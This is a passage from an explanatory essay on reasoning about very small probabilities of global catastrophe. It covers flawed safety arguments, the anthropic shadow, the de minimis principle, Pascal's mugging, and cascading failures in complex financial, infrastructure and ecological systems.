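Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

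A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many errors don't change a paper's main conclusion, but some do. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young. Nobody knew about heat from radioactive decay at the time.

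A flaw in a safety argument does not make disaster likely. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge usually stands anyway. If the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster should be roughly what a sensible person would have believed without it, and the overall estimate of the risk depends heavily on that number.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
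|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

*All rows assume a calculated chance of one in a billion and a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.*

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified what they saw as a gap in the safety argument. Correcting for it made the risk look smaller, with a new limit below one in a trillion a year.

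Doubt about an argument can move an estimate in either direction, but an estimate of one in a billion can't fall by much, so correcting nearly any mistake that matters would raise it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the same point about the risk from engineered pathogens. People still needn't fear every action they can't prove safe. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Since nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, dropping the pencil seems no more dangerous than holding on to it.

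They also apply the argument to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Low estimates that hold up

Some tiny probabilities are well supported. A lottery operator can trust a one in 10 million chance of winning because it knows how the draw works and can check its predictions against millions of tickets.

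The one in 120,000 chance that an asteroid over a kilometre wide will hit Earth in the next century is also fairly secure. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a mistake has made the whole asteroid search worthless. In that case, the risk would return to the long-run rate of about one in 6,000 a century. The possibility of such a mistake adds only one in 6 million to the estimate, an increase of 2%.

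Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic is one in 625,000 over a century. There is no long-run rate to support this estimate, and it leaves out future advances in biotechnology. If there is even a 1% chance that those advances make the true risk 1%, that possibility adds one in 10,000 to the risk, more than 60 times the original estimate.

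Researchers can make a low estimate more secure by finding a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. In case that was wrong, the study also argued that cosmic rays would make similar black holes in very dense stars, and that any dangerous kind would have destroyed those stars long ago. If each argument had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. In practice the chance is probably higher, because both arguments use some of the same physics.

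Even several good arguments can't justify some of the probabilities people have given. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of that study's two authors, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Thirteen independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing, would still leave a 10⁻³⁹ chance that they all failed, which is ten times that figure. Nobody can be sure enough of the reasoning to support such a low probability, though the disaster may well be that unlikely.

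### The anthropic shadow

If a volcanic eruption had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count it. People who study the past will therefore always find that their own species has survived, however dangerous its history was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the historical record look too safe. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the catastrophes that we could not have found in our own past.

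Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million-year period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 such planets. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive it on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people who can study the past, and 50 of those, or one in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody would ever find one in their planet's past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence in estimates for events of that kind.

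They expect this bias to affect frequency estimates for hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and that scientists study mainly through traces on Earth, such as large impacts and eruptions. Counting asteroids with telescopes mostly avoids it. The bias should also be small when estimating the risk of nuclear war from the 81 years without one, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them.

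Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation shows what survivors would see if the true chance were 50%, whereas researchers know what happened and want to estimate the true chance. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because life is more likely to last on a planet where they are.

Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and a million calm ones, each with a one in 11 chance. Every eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. After 11 periods, about 540 dangerous planets and 38,600 calm ones will have survivors and a record of exactly one eruption. A survivor with that record is therefore about 72 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a dangerous one, and on a calm planet the true chance of an eruption matches the frequency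 in the record.

Someone who believes in the shadow could reply that she should take her survival for granted, since only survivors can ask the question. She would then compare only survivors' records. About 39% of surviving populations on dangerous planets have exactly one eruption in their record, compared with 10% on calm planets, so the same evidence would favour the dangerous rate by about four to one.

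The dispute is therefore about whether survival counts as evidence. Thomas argues that it does by imagining a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian would surely count the long survival of life on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions, so it is hard to see why that person should reach a different conclusion. Thomas concedes that part of the argument depends on disputed principles about how to reason from one's own existence, but the argument fits how people reason in other cases. For example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he would not have been alive to observe any other outcome.

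If Thomas is right, the gap Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider safety argument was not a real flaw, because they were correcting for the same kind of selection effect.

The dispute affects the bound on natural extinction less than the planet example suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a species needs a long time before it can study its own past. If that ability arises by chance at a steady rate, however slow, the 1 in 87,000 limit rises to about 1 in 53,000 at most. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and would have a much shorter history than ours. The limit fails only if science almost never arises in much less than 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Thomas thinks even the correction to 1 in 53,000 is unnecessary.

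The two approaches also give similar results for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by reasoning from Earth's fairly late formation in the history of the universe. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait for such an event is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas doesn't correct for the shadow and applies the arithmetic of the rule of three to the universe's 13.7 billion years, which gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the shadow, estimates that the shadow shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases but still leaves at least millions of years.

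## Whether it is reasonable to treat a very small probability as zero

It might be sensible to act as if a probability of one in a trillion were zero. The de minimis principle is the rule that people may ignore probabilities below some level when they make decisions. The philosopher Martin Smith traces the name to a legal maxim, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". The principle is a claim about what people may reasonably do, unlike the threshold of concern in the insurance experiments, which describes what they do. Some good arguments support the principle, but most published estimates of the probability of nuclear war and engineered pandemics are too high for those arguments to apply.

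### Thresholds from Buffon to modern regulators

In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below one in 10,000. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that Buffon took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about.

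In the twentieth century, Émile Borel treated a probability of one in a million as negligible for one person. For everyone on Earth, he lowered the threshold to one in a thousand trillion to account for a population in the billions.

Regulators had a more practical reason to want a threshold. American laws on environmental and technological risks often contain absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet, according to Fiksel in *De Minimis Risk*. A common solution is to ignore a lifetime risk below one in a million, the level the Food and Drug Administration uses for cancer from traces of animal drugs in food.

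The practical case for ignoring small risks is that almost anything is possible and nobody has time to consider it all. A commenter on Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* recalled fearing as a child that moving might break an atom and cause a nuclear explosion. Ignoring that possibility was much better than sitting still to prevent an explosion.

But limited attention justifies ignoring small expected losses, and a small probability may not mean a small expected loss. A one in a billion chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of a tenth of a cent, which isn't worth a minute's thought. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight lives, and an official could reasonably spend an afternoon on it. Fiksel's version of the principle sets the threshold on expected loss for this kind of reason, so it gives much less support to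 dismissing global catastrophes.

### Pascal's mugging

A stronger argument for treating very small probabilities as zero starts from a problem with expected value. In a story by Nick Bostrom, based on earlier discussions by Yudkowsky and others, a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if the money is worth ten happy days to him, paying has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the stranger is honest is above one in 10¹⁷. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower than that, the stranger can promise more days.

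Pascal could give the stranger's promise a probability of exactly zero, but Kosonen points out that no evidence could then change his mind, even if the stranger took him to the "Seventh Dimension" and showed him the magic. Pascal could also become more sceptical as the promises grow. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less believable, raising the offer doesn't help the stranger. This is a reasonable reply to a mugger, but probabilities aren't guaranteed to fall that fast in every case.

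The same problem can arise with claims about catastrophe. Kosonen retells a version in which a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a disease will soon make the Earth uninhabitable. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also developing a vaccine and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal could save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. If a tiny chance of saving everyone always outweighs ordinary concerns, Pascal has to spend his life looking for such chances.

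The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that it works best over many decisions, but a lifetime contains too few decisions for this to apply if the payoff is rare enough. Someone who took a one in a billion gamble every day for 80 years would have about a one in 34,000 chance of ever winning.

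Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion. He derives it from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Monton would pay $50, which makes sense if he ignores any game longer than 50 tosses.

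Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, defended a weaker claim in 2014, that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains his argument by comparing decisions to carpentry. A plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide may allow an error of 2 mm, because a board within that range works just as well. Smith thinks rules for decisions must allow some error too. But a carpenter can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, whereas a tiny chance of an enormous loss may change which choice is best.

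Rethink Priorities considers it easier to defend ignoring probabilities that the evidence can't distinguish from zero. Suppose a stranger asks for a dollar and promises a billion dollars tomorrow. A second stranger might also offer two billion, but only to people who refused the first. Refusing is better if the second payout is more than half as likely as the first, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether it is. Ignoring both possibilities seems better than comparing two invented probabilities.

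### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's threshold for treating a probability as zero is about 200 billion times Monton's, and neither man could give a compelling reason for his exact figure. Monton accepts that people may choose different thresholds, within reason. That freedom may be acceptable for someone deciding how to bet, but it is harder to justify when one person's choice of threshold determines which risks other people face.

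Martin Peterson proposes leaving the threshold for negligible risks vague. People can agree that some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't, just as they can recognise a tall person without agreeing on a minimum height. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) reply that even a vague threshold has to depend on how many people are at risk. Peterson writes that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but in an imaginary population of 10²⁰, that risk would kill 100 million people. Martin Smith proposes ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of using a probability threshold, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this version too.

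Any threshold can also make people indifferent between two options when one is plainly better. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. If the committee treats that risk as zero, it has no reason to prefer the safe paint.

Kosonen shows that using the ignored probabilities to break ties can still favour the worse option. In her example, with a threshold of 3%, two gambles pay the following amounts in four possible situations.

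| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Gamble B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the chance of $100 is below 3% in both gambles, so the rule ignores that prize. This leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, which averages $5.05 once the probabilities are rescaled to total 100%. B is left with equal chances of $10 and nothing, which averages $5. Because A's average is higher, the rule picks A, and a tie-breaker would not apply.

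### How finely to divide the outcomes

Whether a probability falls below a threshold depends on how people describe the outcome. Toby Ord estimates a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century, which is well above Buffon's threshold. If that risk is spread evenly over the century's roughly 877,000 hours, the chance that the catastrophe begins in any particular hour is about one in 26 million. Someone who treats each hour as a separate outcome could use even the regulators' threshold to ignore every hour, and therefore the whole risk.

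*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a repair called tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the total probability at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change where the pieces fall in the ranking. If the threshold is one in 10,000 and the chance of extinction is one in 30, a person can ignore at most one in 10,000 of probability at the bad end, and must still consider nearly all of the extinction risk.

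Tail discounting can count a risk whose probability is below the threshold. Kosonen argues that it would not exclude extinction if worse futures, such as ones full of suffering, were likely enough to fill the part of the ranking it ignores at the bottom.

This is the best version of the principle, but it also has problems. Kosonen shows that a trader could lead someone who follows it through a series of choices to a sure loss. Cibinel (2023) argues that anyone who follows a precise rule for ignoring tiny probabilities must either still accept some extreme long shots or have circular preferences.

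### Small risks that add up

For global catastrophes, the most serious objection is that many negligible risks can add up to one that isn't negligible. Suppose there are 100 independent ways for civilisation to collapse this century, each with a probability of 0.1%. A planner with a 1% threshold drops the first because 0.1% is too small, then drops the other 99 for the same reason. But the chance that at least one of them happens is

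1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The planner has treated a risk of almost one in ten as zero, without making a mistake about any single probability.

The same thing can happen when a risk is spread over many people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but somebody will probably be hit. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that officials who judge such a risk separately for each small group could ignore an almost certain death.

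The same problem can also arise over a series of choices. According to Kosonen, Yoaav Isaacs raised it in 2016, and Nicholas Smith and Monton replied that people should judge similar choices together. In the example of 100 catastrophes, the planner would compare the 9.5% total with the 1% threshold and take the risk seriously. The total would stay below 1% only if each of the 100 risks were about 0.01% or less.

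Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can apply the de minimis principle to total risk. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider everyone it might ever affect, along with all the other chemicals that people might introduce later. After doing that work, the regulator would no longer save any effort by using the principle. Terje Aven and a colleague defend it as a "useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

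This difficulty seems less serious for global catastrophes than for chemicals. There are far fewer known causes, and forecasters already estimate the chance of extinction from all causes together. A planner can start with that total without having to show that each cause is likely enough to matter.

Actions to prevent a catastrophe can add up in the same way. Rethink Priorities describes a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and a billion people can each fire a missile at a moderate cost. Each missile has a one in a billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile works is about 63%. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

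People act on small chances in everyday life. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that rules out work on humanity's long-term survival without also ruling out voting, wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. In the seat-belt study, the risk of dying on a single car journey was below even the regulators' threshold.

### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

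Never ignoring a small probability also has unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good trade. He then keeps offering new tickets, each with ten times the years of the last and 99.9% of its probability.

After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving them 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, and almost certainly dies that night. The trades seem terrible together, even though each one seemed good. There are three ways to respond.

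- **Refuse one of the trades.** At some point the person must turn down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- **Accept them all.** The person must then prefer an almost worthless ticket to a year of life for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it also means paying Pascal's mugger if he promises enough.
- **Deny that the comparisons add up.** The person can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Preferences like these are open to exploitation by a trader.

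Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is a form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, and it has especially strange results near the threshold. They point out that a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would count for no more than a chance just above it of creating one. Likewise, a chance just below the threshold of killing everyone would be no worse than a chance just above it of killing one person. They don't consider the threshold view tenable.

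Recklessness leads to equally strange decisions. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is nearly certain that no one can achieve an infinite reward. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything they have looking for one, and never build the excellent society they could have had.

Beckstead and Thomas don't claim to know which option is right. Their result gives some support to people who ignore tiny probabilities, because an odd consequence isn't enough to refute a view when every alternative has one too. But it gives no reason to prefer a threshold of one in 10,000 to one in two quadrillion, and the chance that the devil's last ticket works is far smaller than either.

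### Whether the thresholds cover the catastrophes people dismiss

The table compares three thresholds with estimates for this century. The forecasts by superforecasters and the public run to 2100.

| Outcome and source | Estimated chance | Below 1 in 10,000? | Below 1 in a million? | Below 1 in 2 quadrillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, any cause (Ord) | 1 in 6 | No | No | No |
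| Nuclear catastrophe (superforecasters) | 1 in 25 | No | No | No |
| Extinction, any cause (superforecasters) | 1 in 100 | No | No | No |
| Extinction from pathogens (superforecasters) | 1 in 8,300 | No | No | No |
| Impact of an asteroid over 1 km wide (Ord) | 1 in 120,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen (lowest estimate) | 1 in 625,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction, any cause (public, "1 in X" format) | 1 in 15 million | Yes | Yes | No |
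| Extinction from an asteroid over 10 km wide (Kosonen) | 1 in 15 billion | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war and pathogens are above Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, and every estimate is above Monton's. The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure for a black-hole disaster is below Monton's threshold, but no argument is reliable enough to support it.

However, Buffon's threshold was for a single day, which makes a large difference. If Ord's one in six is spread evenly over a century, the daily chance of an existential catastrophe is about one in 200,000, and both Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored it. The superforecasters' figure implies a daily chance of extinction of about one in 3.6 million, which is also below the regulators' number.

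Treating a very small probability as zero is probably how many people accept that a nuclear war could happen and still live as if it won't. Someone deciding whether to go to work this morning can reasonably ignore a war that is very unlikely to start today. The same habit works poorly for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty or build a telescope, because the government has to consider all the years in which the decision will matter.

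Individuals have a better excuse for ignoring a risk when they have little chance of making a difference than when disaster is unlikely. Kosonen cites estimates that finding the remaining asteroids over ten kilometres wide would cost at most $1.2 billion and might reduce the risk of extinction from them by 5%. On those figures, a $10,000 donation would reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 36,000 trillion, below even Monton's threshold. The whole programme would reduce it by about one in 300 billion, above his threshold but far below the regulators'. But as in the missile case, judging each donation separately could stop a worthwhile programme from getting enough money. Kosonen argues that people should consider what they can achieve as a group.

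The uncertainty of the estimates would be a good reason to dismiss these catastrophes if the evidence couldn't distinguish the risk from zero and errors in both directions were equally bad. Rethink Priorities accepts that there is good reason to use a higher figure when ignoring a risk could be disastrous and an unnecessary precaution would only waste money.

Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics range from one in 625,000 to one in 30. A person who thought the lowest and highest estimates were equally likely to be right should put the risk at about one in 60. To justify a number low enough to ignore, they would need a reason to be nearly certain that the high estimate is wrong.

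## Whether a more complex world is more likely to suffer a systemic crisis

A planner who judges all catastrophic risks together needs to know whether the total risk is growing. Many researchers think it is, because the world has more parts and more connections between them than it used to. They worry about a systemic crisis, a breakdown that spreads across systems such as finance, food, power and government.

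The view that a more complex world is more likely to suffer a systemic crisis combines three claims that need separate evidence. The claims are that more hazards raise the chance that at least one will strike, that connections let one failure spread, and that complexity makes danger harder to estimate. There is better evidence that complexity makes the worst possible crisis larger than that it makes crises more frequent.

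### More hazards, and hazards that strike together

If hazards are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one strikes is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.1% from AI, 1.8% from pathogens and 0.05% from non-human causes. If these risks are independent, the combined chance is about 7.8%. A new technology with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would raise the total to about 9.6%.

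A new hazard always raises the total risk if the old ones stay the same, but often they don't. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. A longer list of dangers therefore doesn't by itself show that the overall risk has grown.

Hazards may also share causes or trigger each other. Suppose two crises would each have a 10% chance of happening in a given decade if they were unconnected.

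| Relationship between the crises | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Shared causes, so half of the cases coincide | 15% | 5% |
| Always happen together | 10% | 10% |
| The first triggers the second half the time | 19% | 5.5% |

In the second and third rows, each crisis still has a 10% chance. Positive correlation makes a decade less likely to have any crisis, because the two crises tend to fall in the same decades, but it makes a decade with both five or ten times as likely. In the last row, the first crisis causes extra cases of the second, whose chance rises to 14.5%. The chance of at least one crisis stays at 19%, because the extra cases occur only in decades that already have the first crisis.

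Two crises at once can do more than twice the harm of one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world recovering from a nuclear war that can't find the resources to divert an asteroid. They also note that several past mass extinctions were probably so severe because different stresses reinforced each other. The asteroid that hit 66 million years ago struck an environment already under strain from huge volcanic eruptions in India.

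### How far one failure spreads

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure triggers others. In the simplest model, each one triggers R more on average. The first failure leads to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

| R | Average number of failures | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|
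| 0.5 | 2 | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1 in 60 |

*The last column assumes that the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent events.*

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the average cascade five times as large, but makes very large cascades hundreds of millions of times as likely. If R is above 1, a cascade may continue until every part that can fail has failed.

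The model also shows how a dangerous system can look safe. Even when R is 0.9, about 41% of failures trigger no others. An engineer who estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect an average of 10 failures per cascade, when the true average is 20.

If each part of a system has k links, and each link passes on a failure with probability q, then R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is roughly k times q. Doubling the links doubles R if q stays the same. But a company with 20 suppliers can probably survive losing one more easily than a company with two, so q may fall as k rises. Much of the disagreement about whether more connections make a crisis more likely is about which effect is larger.

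### When extra connections help

In the working paper *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures* (the basis for a 2002 article), the sociologist Duncan Watts modelled a network in which each member fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed. If that share is 20%, a firm with four partners fails when one of them does, because one is 25% of four, but a firm with ten partners survives one partner's failure.

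A single failure can spread across a large random network of this kind only if the average number of connections is greater than 1 and less than 1 divided by the threshold, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). With a 20% threshold, that range is between 1 and 5. Below it, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it, most members have too many working neighbours for one failure to bring them down.

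More connections can make a network either more or less dangerous, depending on how connected it already is. Watts found that near the upper end of the range of connectivity where large cascades can occur, nearly all shocks die out quickly, but a rare one spreads almost everywhere. People who looked only at the record of ordinary shocks would think such a network was very stable.

Real firms and people don't all have the same threshold. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) reports that extra connections help a failure spread when enough members have low thresholds and suppress it when few do. To predict the effect of more trade or lending, researchers would need to know how many firms are close to failure, which is usually harder to find out than who trades with whom.

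Watts's model leaves out the size of the initial shock. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found that dense links between banks absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

If the failed bank owed $55 million to a single lender, that lender would fail and pass $45 million of the loss to its own lender. Losses would continue along the chain until five banks besides the first had failed. If the failed bank had borrowed the same amount equally from all 19 others, each would lose about $2.9 million and none would fail.

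If the loss is $300 million, each of the 19 banks loses $15.8 million and every bank fails. If the banks had instead lent only within four separate groups of five, the four other banks in the first group would fail and the other 15 would survive. A regulator would choose dense links to prevent common small failures, but would want some separation to guard against a rare large loss.

### Networks that depend on each other

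Power stations need communications to operate, and communications equipment needs power. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. In their basic model, each node in one network needs a particular node in the other.

When some nodes in one of two interdependent networks fail, the nodes that depend on them in the other network stop working. This cuts off other parts of the second network, and the nodes in the first that depend on those parts then fail too. Failures continue to spread between the networks until the process stops or both networks collapse.

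Suppose nodes have an average of four randomly placed links within their own network. A single network would keep a large connected core until about 75% of its nodes had failed, but the linked pair collapses when initial failures remove about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work together, and just beyond it almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that single networks break down gradually in such models, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly.

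Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. A single network survives random failures better if a few hubs have many links, because a random failure will probably miss the hubs. In a linked pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, so losing that node disables the hub too.

However, the result depends on how failures spread. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) replaced the simple rule with models of how electricity flows through a grid. In all but the most extreme version, closer links between power and communications made the system less vulnerable, because operators with better information could stop failures from spreading. The simpler model does collapse abruptly, but that is weak evidence about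 any particular grid.

The ecologist Robert May asked a more general question in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). He considered a system of S species, in which a share C of all possible pairs interact with typical strength σ, measured against each species' own tendency to return to normal. If the interactions are random, small disturbances almost certainly die away when

σ√(SC) < 1,

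and almost certainly grow when the left side is greater than 1. With σ = 0.2 and a quarter of the pairs interacting, the limit is 100 species. Halving the strength of the interactions raises it to 400.

May's result showed that more varied systems are not automatically more stable, contrary to a common belief. But it assumes that interactions are random, and those in real ecosystems and economies are not. Unstable arrangements tend to disappear, and people repair or redesign the ones they need. So the result is no reason to expect that adding another country or company to the world economy will make it unstable.

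### Normal accidents and the costs of complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and that have too little slack to stop a failure before it spreads. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the problem and reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

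In Perrow's book, even trained operators watching their instruments didn't know what was happening, which supports the claim that complexity hides danger. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail. But unavoidable accidents can still be very rare. Flying is complex and leaves little time to correct mistakes, yet Barnett and Reig Lozano of MIT calculated in 2024 that the risk of death had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

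Aviation may be unusually easy to make safer, because airlines fly millions of times a year and investigators study each crash. There have not been hundreds of global food crises to study in the same way.

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and infrastructure. They deal with the easiest problems first, so each further addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left for an emergency. In Tainter's account, Rome could no longer pay for its army from conquest, so emperors raised taxes and put less silver in the coins.

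This account of declining reserves is plausible but hard to test without an agreed way to measure the resources complexity uses and the benefits it brings. New technology and sources of energy can also allow a society to support a large administration again. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which may not kill many people and may have left some Roman peasants better off because they no longer paid taxes to the empire.

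In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim is more concerned with whether modern societies could recover. Competition rewards companies that cut spare stock and backup equipment, because those that keep them pay the whole cost while others share the benefit in a crisis. People also forget how to do things in older, simpler ways. Each step may be profitable, but together they could leave a world that works well in normal times and can't restart after a long interruption.

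### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes "synchronous failure", a theory of global crises that the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues published in 2015. The theory begins with three trends: human activity has grown, connections have multiplied, and diversity has declined. The world relies on a few staple grains, for example, and a few companies and countries dominate their production.

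Homer-Dixon and colleagues thought these trends would produce crises in several ways. Pressure can build slowly until a system suddenly fails, several pressures can coincide, or a failure can spread from one system to another. Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and others later defined a "polycrisis" as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and leave humanity worse off than they would separately.

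The Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre, uses a model that separates slow stresses from the events that trigger a crisis. Long drought and rising debt are stresses, and a bank failure or an assassination could be a trigger. Triggers are largely unpredictable, but researchers can track stresses and look for ones that affect several systems. Tracking stresses would help them find weak points even if it couldn't give the probability of a crisis.

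Several crises can happen at once by chance, even if they aren't entangled. Suppose ten global systems are each in crisis in 20% of years, independently of the others. Four or more of them will be in crisis together in about 12% of years. To show that crises are entangled, researchers need evidence that one made another more likely or worse, or that crises coincide more often than they would by chance.

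Gambhir, Hendel-Blackford and colleagues (2026), in *The urgency of building systemic risk capacity in a polycrisis world*, call the world "ill-equipped" for interconnected crises. That may well be right whether or not such crises are becoming more common, because government departments usually handle finance, food and health separately.

### Three modern failures

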